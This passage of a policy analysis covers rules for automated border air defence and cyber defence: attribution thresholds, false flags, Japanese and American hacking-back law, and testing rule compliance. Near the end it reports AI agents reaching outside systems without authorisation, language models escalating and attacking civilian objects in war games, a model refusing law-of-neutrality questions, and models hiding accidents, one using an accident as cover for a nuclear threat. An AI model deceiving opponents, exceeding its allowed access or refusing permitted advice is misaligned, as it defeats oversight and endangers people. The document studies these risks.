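| The neighbour's drone strayed | No |
| A third state diverted the neighbour's drone | Not against the neighbour; against the third state only if the diversion was itself an armed attack |
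| An armed group launched it from the neighbour's soil | Only with the neighbour's consent or under the disputed "unwilling or unable" test |

### NATO's guidance on joint attribution

In September 2026 NATO set up an Integrated Task Force, a group of civilian and military experts with detailed options for responding to incidents. The options include guidance on attributing incidents jointly and coordinating economic pressure on Russia, according to three diplomats quoted by Politico and cited in HotNews.ro's *În ciuda apelurilor din România și Polonia, aliații NATO ezită să aloce*. Nothing in the diplomats' account suggests that the options include a trigger for military force.

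Different allies hold different pieces of the evidence. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, asked them that autumn to share more about suspected Russian operations and their responses to them. In an article published by myportal.gr, *Politico* reported that scattered information can delay attribution, and that anything beyond voluntary sharing would probably need the agreement of all allies. Sharing seems to help. A person familiar with the matter said that without NATO's assistance, investigators would probably have taken longer to link Russia to an attempted sabotage at Leipzig airport.

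Pooling evidence also risks counting the same evidence more than once. If six allies all rely on one American satellite report, their six assessments contain one piece of evidence. Allies who attribute an attack jointly therefore have to track each claim's source, which intelligence services are often reluctant to reveal.

NATO officials do not demand proof of every incident. One told reporters on 1 December that a single derailed train carrying supplies for Ukraine might be an accident, but seven would look different, according to RMF24's *Trzy główne cele Kremla. Alarmujące doniesienia z Kwatery Głównej NATO*. This reasoning is sound for a campaign as a whole and can justify sanctions or more patrols, but it is a much weaker reason to strike a particular launch site, because seven derailments might include five acts of sabotage and two accidents. Drone entries are also less independent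 of one another than derailments. Estonia's 39 entries fell on only 12 days, so one night of jamming could explain several of them.

Governments also find it easier to agree on who was responsible than to agree to say so publicly. In December, NATO ministers considered a joint statement condemning Russia's activities but abandoned it before drafting it. BolNews' *NATO Divided Over Russia Threats Amid Brussels Talks* reported that some governments feared a public accusation would escalate tensions, and that Washington did not want to complicate peace talks. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* (2026) leaves the main responsibility for responding with the attacked country. A government that waits for all its allies to name the attacker may therefore wait indefinitely, so it should have its own procedure.

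### Rules that invite a false flag

A false-flag attack is staged to look like somebody else's. If everyone knows that a country retaliates automatically, a third party that wants a war between that country and its neighbour only has to supply the evidence that triggers retaliation.

Suppose an armed group values provoking a strike on the neighbour at 20 units and puts the downside of each attempt, including the risk of exposure, at 1 unit. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. The group gains 17 units per attempt on average if it can fool an automatic rule nine times in ten, but loses 0.6 units on average if it faces a government that investigates and is fooled one time in 50.

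Schelling argued for automatic retaliation because certainty deters. But if retaliation against a neighbour is certain, anyone who wants that neighbour punished has a reason to fake an attack from it. Publishing the exact criteria increases this risk, since a forger then knows which model of drone to buy and where to launch it.

A forger gains much less by triggering automatic interception. The station simply shoots down the forger's drone, although someone might send drones repeatedly to use up its missiles.

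A guilty state can also exploit the possibility of a false flag, so a government that waits until no one can offer another explanation will never act. Coca-Constantinescu reports that Romania and NATO's military headquarters identified the Galați drone as Russian, while Vladimir Putin suggested it might have been Ukrainian and pointed to the drones in the Baltic states that had turned out to be Ukrainian.

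### The case against waiting for certainty

Demanding near-certainty before responding rewards attackers who can deny what they did. If an attacker arranges its operations so that the evidence never supports more than 69 percent confidence, a government that requires 95 percent for any response will never respond. Julianne Smith, the American ambassador to NATO from 2021 to 2024, makes this case in *Russia’s Hybrid Warfare Is Becoming More Brazen*. She argues that responding case by case is not deterrence, and that Putin has every reason to continue while he loses only a drone with each provocation. Ivasiv (2026), in *Managing the Skies*, notes that treating incursions as "incidents" avoids escalation but also keeps most of them below the level at which NATO treats them as a crisis.

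CEPA's *Russian Incursions Expose NATO’s Frail Air Defenses* recommends that allies assume the incursions are deliberate, because Moscow will always deny responsibility. That assumption is a sensible reason to buy radars, but it would be reckless to build it into a retaliation rule. An analyst who starts out certain that an incursion was deliberate cannot be swayed by any evidence, including the kind that cleared Russia of the missile strike at Przewodów.

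The best reply to Smith is to drop the single threshold. A response is worth making if the chance that the accusation is right, multiplied by the benefit of responding, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of a mistake. If a mistaken strike does 19 times as much harm as a justified one does good, the break-even probability is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent. Milder responses have lower break-even probabilities. The harm figures below are invented.

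| Response | Harm if mistaken ÷ benefit if justified | Chance of a deliberate attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the drone down | Does not depend on intent | None |
| Protest and send more patrols | 0.25 | 20% |
| Expel diplomats | 1 | 50% |
| Impose heavy sanctions | 4 | 80% |
| Strike the launch site | 19 | 95% |

At 69 percent, the government in the example could protest, reinforce the border and expel diplomats while its analysts kept working. NATO did something similar after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. Mark Rutte announced a new operation to protect the eastern flank while the assessment was still under way, and said Russia had violated NATO airspace "whether or not" it had acted deliberately, according to DW. Romania responded to the Galați drone by closing a Russian consulate, which it can reopen if it turns out to have been wrong. It could not undo a strike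 that had killed people.

Waiting also helps to identify the attacker, because wreckage and intercepted messages take time to analyse. But a late strike is normally an unlawful reprisal, so a state that waits usually has to retaliate with sanctions, expulsions or countermeasures. The NATO official who spoke on 1 December said that a response need not take the same form as the attack.

Graded responses may not deter very well. Russian drones entered Romania again in August, after the consulate had closed, which gives Smith's argument some support. But it doesn't show that strikes would have worked better, and no response can deter incursions that happen because a drone has accidentally gone off course.

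### Writing the threshold and certifying it

"Retaliate only when sure who did it" is too vague, because a frightened minister may feel sure very quickly. The rule should instead require a signed certificate before any use of force against the source of an attack. The certificate should contain:

1. The full claim, that a named state launched or steered the weapon and meant it to strike this country. The threshold has to apply to the whole claim. If analysts are 95 percent sure of each of three independent parts, they are only 86 percent sure of all three.
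2. The starting chance and the reasons for it.
3. At least two pieces of evidence that a single error or deception could not have produced, including one that does not depend on satellite navigation. Evidence from a state that would benefit from the strike does not count towards the two.
4. The most plausible innocent explanation, the most plausible false flag, and the reasons for rejecting each.
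5. An expiry time, such as 24 hours, after which the analysts must look at the evidence again.

The head of the national intelligence assessment staff should sign the attribution finding after a second team has argued the case for an accident or a false flag. The battery commander should not sign it, because the battery has only the track, and neither should the minister who will decide on the strike, because someone who already wants to act is a poor judge of whether the evidence is good enough. A legal adviser must then separately confirm that force would be lawful. Allies can also contribute evidence and sign, but the rule should state whether a missing allied signature blocks the strike.

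Software can check that the certificate exists, names the right target and has not expired, but it should not calculate the percentage. In the power station's pseudo-code, a strike on a launch site now requires the certificate as well as the government's approval, while interception near the station requires no certificate.

On the night of the Przewodów explosion, the case against Russia would have failed on at least two counts. It rested mainly on an unnamed official's claim and the fact that the missile was Russian-made, and nobody could yet rule out a stray Ukrainian interceptor.

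The 95 percent figure is still a human estimate, and analysts under pressure can convince themselves they have reached it. The best check is for the same office to write an estimate after every ordinary incursion, before investigators have finished examining the wreckage, and then compare it with what they find. If one in five of the claims it rated at 95 percent turns out to be wrong, ministers should know that before they rely on the office's signature.

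## Writing the rules for automated cyber defence

A power station's network comes under attack far more often than its airspace does, and software already handles most of those attacks without human approval. Blocking a connection harms nobody abroad, but a defensive program can also break into a computer in another country in under a second, before anyone at the station knows it has crossed a border.

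### Why borders are hard to see in a network

A network defender has only an IP address, the number other computers use to send replies, whereas a battery's radar measures where a drone is. The address does not show who controls the machine. A company in one country may have registered it for a machine in another, and a cloud provider may give it to a different customer a week later.

Attackers also deliberately route their attacks through other people's computers. They take over a poorly protected computer, use it to take over another, and attack from there. If the chain runs through three countries, the victim's logs show only the last computer in it. Tracing the attack back a step means reading that computer's records, either with the owner's help or by breaking in. Breaking in to follow the trail is cross-border pursuit carried out by software, and each step may lead into a new country.

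States, like criminals, use other people's computers as relays. Schneier, in *NSA/GCHQ/CSEC Infecting Innocent Computers Worldwide*, describes leaked slides about a database that British and Canadian intelligence agencies kept of computers they might use this way.

An attacker who sends a flood of junk traffic needs no reply, so the return address can be false. An intruder who wants to give commands and read the results needs a working connection, so that address is normally genuine, but it often belongs to another victim. A program that strikes back at an address may well hit a bystander, a risk that is lower for a battery firing at an approaching drone because it hits the weapon itself.

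### A ladder of responses

In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) give American companies the rule of thumb that a defender's actions inside its own network are generally lawful, while anything that reaches beyond it carries legal risk. Limiting automatic action to that network is also sensible, because the owner can usually repair mistakes made there.

| Response | At the power station | Does it leave the network? | Rule |
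|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuse traffic from an address | No | Automatic |
| Isolate | Disconnect an infected computer | No | Automatic for listed office computers; the operator decides for turbine controls |
| Deceive | Lead the intruder into a fake control system | No, if the decoy only records | Automatic |
| Collect evidence | Keep logs; plant a file that reports where someone opens it | Logs stay inside; a stolen file reports from outside | Logs automatic; government approval for tracking outside |
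| Disable a foreign server | Stop a machine that relays or directs the attack | Yes | Government, case by case, after trying the owner and the host state |
| Damage the attacker's systems | Wipe the attacker's own computers | Yes | Government, case by case, with the attribution certificate |

Isolating a system doesn't harm other countries, but it can be damaging at home. If the software could disconnect the turbine controls by itself, an attacker could shut down the station just by looking threatening enough to trigger the disconnection.

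Rules for gathering evidence are hard to write because the same tool can operate both inside and outside the owner's network. In the United States, a marked file that reports its location is lawful inside that network. If a thief copies the file and it keeps reporting from the thief's computer, the owner may have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The software should therefore turn off reporting by default for any file that leaves the network.

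Defenders who want a foreign server stopped can also go to court. Raghavan and colleagues recount that in 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order and disabled the addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal network of hijacked computers. In 2026 Google used court-authorised seizures to remove dozens of domains belonging to another network. Going to court is too slow to stop an intrusion in progress, but it means a judge decides whether the target is the right one.

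The ladder also helps define "active", a word the Sanremo handbook uses without definition in its rule on computer network defence. A drafter could define it as reading, changing or stopping anything on a machine that the defender neither owns nor has permission to use. The last two rungs would then always need special permission, but blocking, isolating and deceiving would not.

### Keeping software inside its own network

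The nearest thing to a geofence is a list of the machines that a defensive program may touch. "Our network and anything connected to it" is too broad an entry, since an attacker's computer is connected to it too. Raghavan and colleagues describe how an AI agent could treat a compromised switch or server inside the network as one more system to examine, then follow its connection out to computers that belong to somebody else. The organisation remains liable even though no employee chose to access those computers.

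In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems without authorisation, so instructing a defensive program to stay inside its permitted network is not enough. The limit should be enforced separately, as with a runtime monitor, by a device that drops any traffic from the program to a machine that isn't on the permitted list. The program should not have the password for that device.

The list needs a safety margin, as a border does. It should leave out machines that the station shares with a cloud provider's other customers, because action against one customer's virtual computer can disturb others on the same hardware. Entries for rented machines should also expire, perhaps daily, because their addresses may pass to someone else within days.

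### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine about a program called MonsterMind. He described it as still "in the works", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. The passage quoted in Statewatch's *USA NSA James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden* describes a program that would block a foreign attack at the point of entry, as other programs had done for decades, and then fire back with no human involvement. Because the account rests on Snowden's word, it is weaker evidence of what the NSA built than of what people feared.

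Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries. The Daily Beast's *NSA Bot Can Start Cyberwar Automatically* (2014) quotes him as saying that someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

An expert quoted in Infowarrior's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, a mailing-list copy of a Wired article, thought that anyone building such a system would know that nearly all attacks are relayed through innocent people's machines. He still considered counterattacks a problem, and that seems right. Even if the designers know this, their program would still have to tell from outside, within a second, whether a machine is a relay or the attacker's own computer.

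Snowden also objected on privacy grounds. He said the NSA would have to intercept all traffic to recognise abnormal traffic, and he considered such interception a violation of the Fourth Amendment, the American constitutional limit on searches. This objection applies even if the program only blocks traffic.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has written one of the most detailed public procedures for acting against foreign servers. Its parliament passed the law in May 2025, and since 1 October 2026 it has allowed the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, to enter a server and disable it before it does damage. Disabling a server can mean deleting the malicious program, according to Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026). The police handle most attacks, including those by hacker groups, and the Self-Defence Forces join them when an attack is serious enough to affect national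 security.

The power applies below the level of an armed attack on Japan, as The Record notes, so the government does not have to invoke self-defence to use it. Approval works roughly like this:

1. The government learns of an attack or an imminent one. Operators of power plants, railways and other key infrastructure must now report breaches.
2. Officials discuss whether to act, if necessary at the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs.
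3. If the machine is abroad, the police must consult the foreign minister beforehand, under the amended Police Duties Execution Act.
4. An independent body, the Japan Active Cyber Defence Oversight Commission, gives final permission. Its head is Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

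In an emergency, the Act allows the police to act without the commission's approval if there is no time to get it, and to notify the commission afterwards. Some such exception is hard to avoid, but it could weaken the safeguard, because nearly every attack looks urgent to the people handling it. The commission could usefully publish how often the police rely on the exception. The Act gives the power to designated officers, so a government that wanted software to use the exception would have to ask parliament for a much broader power.

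*New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the Japanese authorities may lawfully neutralise relay servers and remotely track watermarked files that attackers have stolen. An American company could be taken to court for doing the same. A targeted relay server may well be a victim's computer.

The powers start in stages. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives 23 November 2027 as the date when the government can begin collecting and acting on communications data. For nearly 14 months before then, Japan can disable servers but lacks one of the main tools it designed for finding them, so it has to rely on reports from companies and foreign governments. The delay gives the oversight body time to settle in before the monitoring begins. This matters because, as Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize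 hostile servers* notes, the monitoring will partly restrict the constitutional right to secrecy of communications.

A senior government figure told TV Asahi that in cyberspace the new power was comparable to being able to strike enemy bases. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) warns that entering a server in a foreign country could count as a pre-emptive act of war. Both overstate the ordinary case, since deleting a program from a relay is much less serious than bombing a launcher. But a foreign government that discovered the entry would have to guess what the Japanese police intended.

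### American rules and "hacking back"

Hacking back usually means breaking into the systems of someone who has attacked you. In the United States, a private company that does this on its own initiative commits a federal crime. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor and defend their own networks, but does not cover operations against the attacker's networks.

Some politicians want to loosen these rules. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to let the president issue letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to attack an enemy's shipping. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported that Congress had not acted on it. Earlier in 2026 an American official assured Europeans that involving the private sector would not mean hacking back or letters of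 marque, according to The Record.

On 12 August 2026, however, President Trump signed a memorandum that gives private companies a part in offensive operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Its main controls are these:

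- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law.
- A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and report at once.
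- The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

The programme is closer to government contracting than to a licence for victims to hack back. A company outside it that hacks its attacker still commits a crime, according to Mondaq's *White House Authorizes Private Sector To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*. The memorandum encourages automation in running the programme, but each operation needs written approval. Software could therefore prepare the paperwork but could not lawfully launch the attack by itself.

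Two details of the memorandum are weaker than they look. It tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. For a strike on a launch site, the burden of proof is reversed, and for good reason. A state that disguises its hackers as criminals could find American companies inside its systems and might treat that as an American attack. The memorandum's examples of mistakes that require a company to stop involve only American people and computers. A foreign hospital is protected only by the company's general duty to stay within the approval and by the ban on actions likely to cause deaths.

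Former officials worry about escalation and liability. *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* (Volz) reports one former intelligence official's concern that companies might be allowed to do things that the government's own security agencies are not. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says that in October officials were choosing people to lead the programme, but had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. Companies would need protection because they could not count on attackers backing down as they did with the FBI. During an operation against a hacking group called Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, and gave up only when they realised whom they were attacking.

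The programme covers law enforcement only. The American military's rules for offensive cyber operations are separate and mostly secret. The FBI's own strategy, published in September 2026, provides for remote disruption tools that a court must authorise and for AI agents subject to human review, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

The argument for automating more is speed. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that in some cases attackers had taken less than three hours from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers. The bureau's advice, listed in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, includes deciding beforehand who can act in an emergency and cutting off access after an account takeover. Both measures apply inside the defender's own network. Three hours is a short time to notice an intruder, but once somebody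 has, it is ample time to phone a minister for authorisation.

### Does entering a foreign server breach sovereignty?

Governments agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects are bad enough, for example if it makes a dam burst. They disagree about operations that do much less, such as entering a server and deleting a file.

The British government holds that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive one from the general principle of sovereignty. On this view, entering a foreign server is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Supporters can point out that states spy on one another's computers constantly and rarely call it a breach of international law.

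France took nearly the opposite position in 2019, treating a cyberattack by another state on French systems as a breach of sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and called any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory unlawful. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers, falls in between. The lawyers accepted that sovereignty is a binding rule, and most agreed that an operation breaches it if it causes physical damage or stops equipment working, but they could not agree about milder effects.

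Japan has said since 2021 that cyber operations can violate sovereignty, so it needs a justification for what its police may now do. One possible justification is necessity, which allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Another is countermeasures, but a state may take these only against a state that is responsible for a wrong, and a country whose hospital has been hacked is usually not responsible for the attack.

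The British position is a poor basis for a standing permission in automated defence, though it is convenient. No one can know in advance which country a relay will be in, and many of the countries where it could be reject the British view. A rule that treats every entry as a possible breach will sometimes be too strict, but the result is usually a delay while the traffic stays blocked.

### The attack through the hospital

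Suppose an intruder in the power station's office network tries to reach the turbine controls at two in the morning. The commands come from a hospital server in the neighbouring country that also holds patients' laboratory results, but the station has only the server's address.

The defensive program blocks the address within a second and disconnects the infected office computer. The operator cuts the link between the offices and the turbine controls, and the staff run the turbines from the control room. None of these steps requires permission from anyone abroad.

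Suppose the attacker has 20 hijacked computers ready and needs five minutes to switch to the next. Blocking the hospital's address gains the station five minutes. Breaking into the hospital's server and disabling it gains the same five minutes, but the hospital also loses its laboratory results. To gain 100 minutes this way, the program would have to disable 20 bystanders' computers. It makes far more sense to accept connections only from a short list of known addresses. That shuts out all 20 computers, although it may also shut out an engineer trying to help from home.

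A flood of traffic is harder to stop from inside the target's own network. If 10,000 hijacked computers each send one megabit per second, the total is ten gigabits per second, and a station with a one-gigabit connection is cut off before its own software can filter anything. Its internet provider can filter the traffic before it reaches that connection. Disabling one of the hijacked computers, such as the hospital's server, would remove only one ten-thousandth of the flood.

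The case for entering the server is strongest if it is directing the other 9,999 machines, because disabling it might then end the attack, at least until the attacker replaces it. Japan's procedure could permit this. The American programme would forbid it if doing so was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but officials could apply that test properly only if they knew that the server belonged to a hospital.

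For this decision, the government needs to know what else the server does, whether its owner has answered, and whether the police can remove the malicious program without stopping the rest. It doesn't need the attribution certificate, because nobody is accusing the neighbour. The quickest way to find out is for the national cyber emergency team to ring its counterpart across the border, which can wake someone at the hospital. The staff there can move the laboratory results to another machine and unplug the server themselves, with no foreign code involved.

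If nobody answers, the station can keep its turbines running from the control room and stay off the internet until morning. As long as it can do that, entering the server isn't the only way to protect the station, and the plea of necessity fails.

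## Testing whether a system keeps its rules

Software can break a rule because a programmer misread it, two rules interact unexpectedly, or a sensor supplies incorrect data. Before the 2003 war, a tester who tried every order in every mode could have discovered that an order to prepare Patriot launchers would fire a missile if the system was in automatic mode.

### A test plan for the power station

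A test plan should include ordinary cases, cases at the edge of each rule, and cases involving lost signals, deception or conflicting orders. Testers write down the correct result of each case before they run it.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One attack drone flies straight at the station | The interceptor waits, then hits it inside the border |
| Edge of a rule | The predicted hit is 7.9 km from the station, then 8.1 km | Automatic fire at 7.9 km; at 8.1 km the system waits for the duty officer |
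| Edge of a rule | The automatic permission expires a second before launch | No automatic shot |
| Lost signal | Jamming cuts the radio link before the officer answers | The system fires near the station and nowhere beyond the border |
| Deception | A false satellite signal shifts the interceptor's position by 4 metres per second | The system uses the radar's position instead |
| Deception | Somebody resends yesterday's approval message | The system rejects it |
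| Conflicting orders | The officer approves a shot just as the operations centre orders everyone to hold fire | No shot |

Testers have to count failures to fire as well as forbidden shots, because a battery that never fired would pass every border test and leave the station undefended. A correct decision can also come too late, since a cruise missile first detected at the border leaves only 20 seconds for the first shot.

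Someone other than the software's programmers should write the tests, because a programmer who misread a rule will probably misread it the same way when writing the test. The testers should also keep some cases secret so that the supplier can't tune the software to pass them.

The team should repeat the whole set of tests after any change to the software, the rules, the stored border or the radar, and whenever another ally takes over the battery. Retesting only the changed part takes less work but is risky, because one misplaced exception can override rules that nobody changed.

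### Trying every combination

The power station's pseudo-code is short enough to test completely. It uses 12 different checks, counting the attribution certificate, and each returns YES, NO or UNKNOWN. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, combinations for each kind of action, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. The testers also need a separate list of things that must never happen, and a second program to check every result against it.

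This test would find at least two faults. Suppose the duty officer approves a shot over the neighbour's territory and the operations centre then orders everyone to hold fire, but jamming stops the order from arriving. The hold-fire check returns UNKNOWN, so the line that blocks shots does not apply, and the battery fires across the border. Cutting the radio link was never supposed to make that possible. The line for cross-border shots should also require a working link and confirmation that no hold-fire order is in force.

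The second fault is that the hold-fire line blocks only a "shot", which the rules define as force against something in the air. A hold-fire order therefore does not stop an approved strike on a launch site. The line should block any use of force.

Trying every combination shows that the logic is right, but it doesn't test whether the information fed into it is accurate. If the system wrongly confirms that nobody is aboard an aircraft, it can apply its rules correctly and still kill the pilot. To find out how often the checks go wrong, the team needs repeated trials with realistic sensor data, aircraft and jamming.

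### What a clean record proves

If the system breaks a rule with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*.

Thirty trials without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 10 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a violation, or about 4,750 with only one violation. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, the team has to restart the count.

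Even a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In the peacetime example, the battery raises 12 alarms a month, or 144 a year. If it broke a rule in one of every 1,000 alarms, the chance of at least one violation in a year would be about 13 percent. Showing that the chance is no more than 1 percent would take roughly 43,000 trials without a violation, far more than anyone could fly with real interceptors.

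Most of the trials therefore have to be simulations, which can all be wrong in the same way. If the simulator assumes that an interceptor turns in 218 m, but a real one carrying its warhead needs 400 m, thousands of simulated runs without a violation don't show that the border margin is wide enough. A few dozen live flights can reveal this error, though they are far too few to prove a low violation rate.

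The trials must also be independent. If the software does the same thing every time a scenario is repeated, running 30 scenarios 100 times each produces 3,000 runs but only 30 independent trials.

Finally, the bound applies only to the conditions in the test. If one test flight in 100 includes spoofing, 3,000 flights contain about 30 spoofed ones, so the violation rate under spoofing could still be up to 10 percent. Averaging over weather this way would be reasonable, because weather does not adapt to the battery's weaknesses. But an attacker who discovers that spoofing works will use it every time, so each kind of deception needs its own 3,000 trials.

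### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The reviewers need the test results to judge how reliably a battery can tell an attack drone from a civilian aircraft. But a favourable review does not mean that the battery will obey the rules of engagement. Reviewers mainly ask whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, which is true of almost any air-defence missile, and they do not judge each shot across a particular border.

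Article 36 does not specify how to test a weapon, or how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. States do not have to publish their reviews, so a neighbour normally can't check them. For the power station, the reviewers could approve a named software version for a stated use, such as automatic fire at uncrewed targets within 8 km. A corrected border map would then require new tests but no new legal review, while permission to fire automatically at crewed aircraft would require both.

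### Logs and investigations

After a missile lands in the neighbouring country, investigators need to know whether the rule was wrong, the software misapplied it, a sensor misled the software, or a person approved something they shouldn't have. The battery should record:

- the versions of the software, rules and border map in force,
- the result of every check and the sensor data behind it,
- every order and approval, with its sender and time of arrival,
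- the shots that the rules blocked as well as those the battery fired.

The system's clocks have to be synchronised. If the radar's clock is two seconds off the launcher's, a missile flying at 600 metres per second appears 1.2 km from where it was, which can make a hit appear to be on the wrong side of the border. The system should also send copies of its records elsewhere as it operates, because an attack may destroy the missile battery and because the people under investigation should not hold the only copy.

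With a complete log, investigators can rerun the software on the same data and reproduce its decision. They can then change one input at a time, for instance by replacing the satellite position with the radar's, to find out which one caused the shot. This works well for a short program with fixed rules, but less well for a language model, which may answer differently each time.

Until they have an answer, the commander should suspend the permission that produced the shot. The case then joins the test set for good.

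Blocked shots deserve attention. If the runtime monitor stops 20 attempted crossings in a month, the monitor is working, but the software that keeps generating them has a fault. If the monitor later receives a false position, it could let one through.

### Systems that change between tests

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that every trial tests the same system. That is reasonable for a fixed program but not for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and a memory to work through a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, promising rigorous testing. The project will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

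*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether existing methods could support a promise that a system will keep its rules. It identified eight assumptions that testers normally make, including that the system's behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. AI agents weaken all eight. An agent's memory of work done since a test can change how it behaves, even if nobody has updated the agent. It may also choose new sources or tools after the test. Because each step's output becomes the next step's input, a small variation can grow.

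Suppose an agent makes the right choice in 99.9 percent of steps and a task takes 50 steps. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a commander would see a failure in about one task in 20, even though testers who checked single steps would report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They think narrower claims are possible if testing methods mature, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that a separate program enforces a particular limit. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner. An expiry date suits rules of engagement because a permission to fire can lapse on the same day as the evidence behind it. They base their conclusions on a review of testing practices, not on trials of a working command system, so they explain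 why tests may mislead but don't measure by how much.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the experimental evidence on AI and the use of force comes from games in which language models play governments. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models each played eight nations over 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly.

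Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that game with one small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether simple changes would make it escalate less. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Another added an instruction of under 50 words telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting. They ran ten games for each version and scored each nation's actions.

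| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are therefore premature. The reductions are large for so little effort, but they do not show that the model became safe. Nuclear actions dropped to zero in the ten games played under the de-escalation instruction, but with so few trials the exact version of the 3/*n* bound still allows nuclear use in up to 26 percent of games.

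Lower escalation also does not guarantee lawful targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have underestimated the harm they accepted.

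The models may well have known the rules they broke. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 percent. GPT-4o tied for the top score but was also among the models that attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's simulations. An exam like this can screen out models that don't know the rules, but it can't show that a model will follow them. Some models also refused to answer questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, declined questions on the law of neutrality, which would be a problem if it were advising a border battery.

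### Accidents that nobody admitted

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Occasionally the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew about the replacement.

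Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The models received notice of their own accidents and a prompt to consider telling the other side, but none told an opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In one game, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that its accident could serve as cover for the deliberate nuclear threat it made next.

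Payne suggests that ambiguity may have been useful to the models, or that such an admission may not have been in their repertoire. A human player might also have kept quiet, but the games had no human players for comparison. Still, after an interceptor strays across a real border, the neighbour urgently needs to hear that it was a mistake. A government that uses a language model as an adviser should make a named officer responsible for saying so, rather than wait for the model to suggest it.

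The accidents also show why a limit needs a margin. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it twice chose an action a few steps below it, and both times an accident escalated that action to all-out nuclear war.

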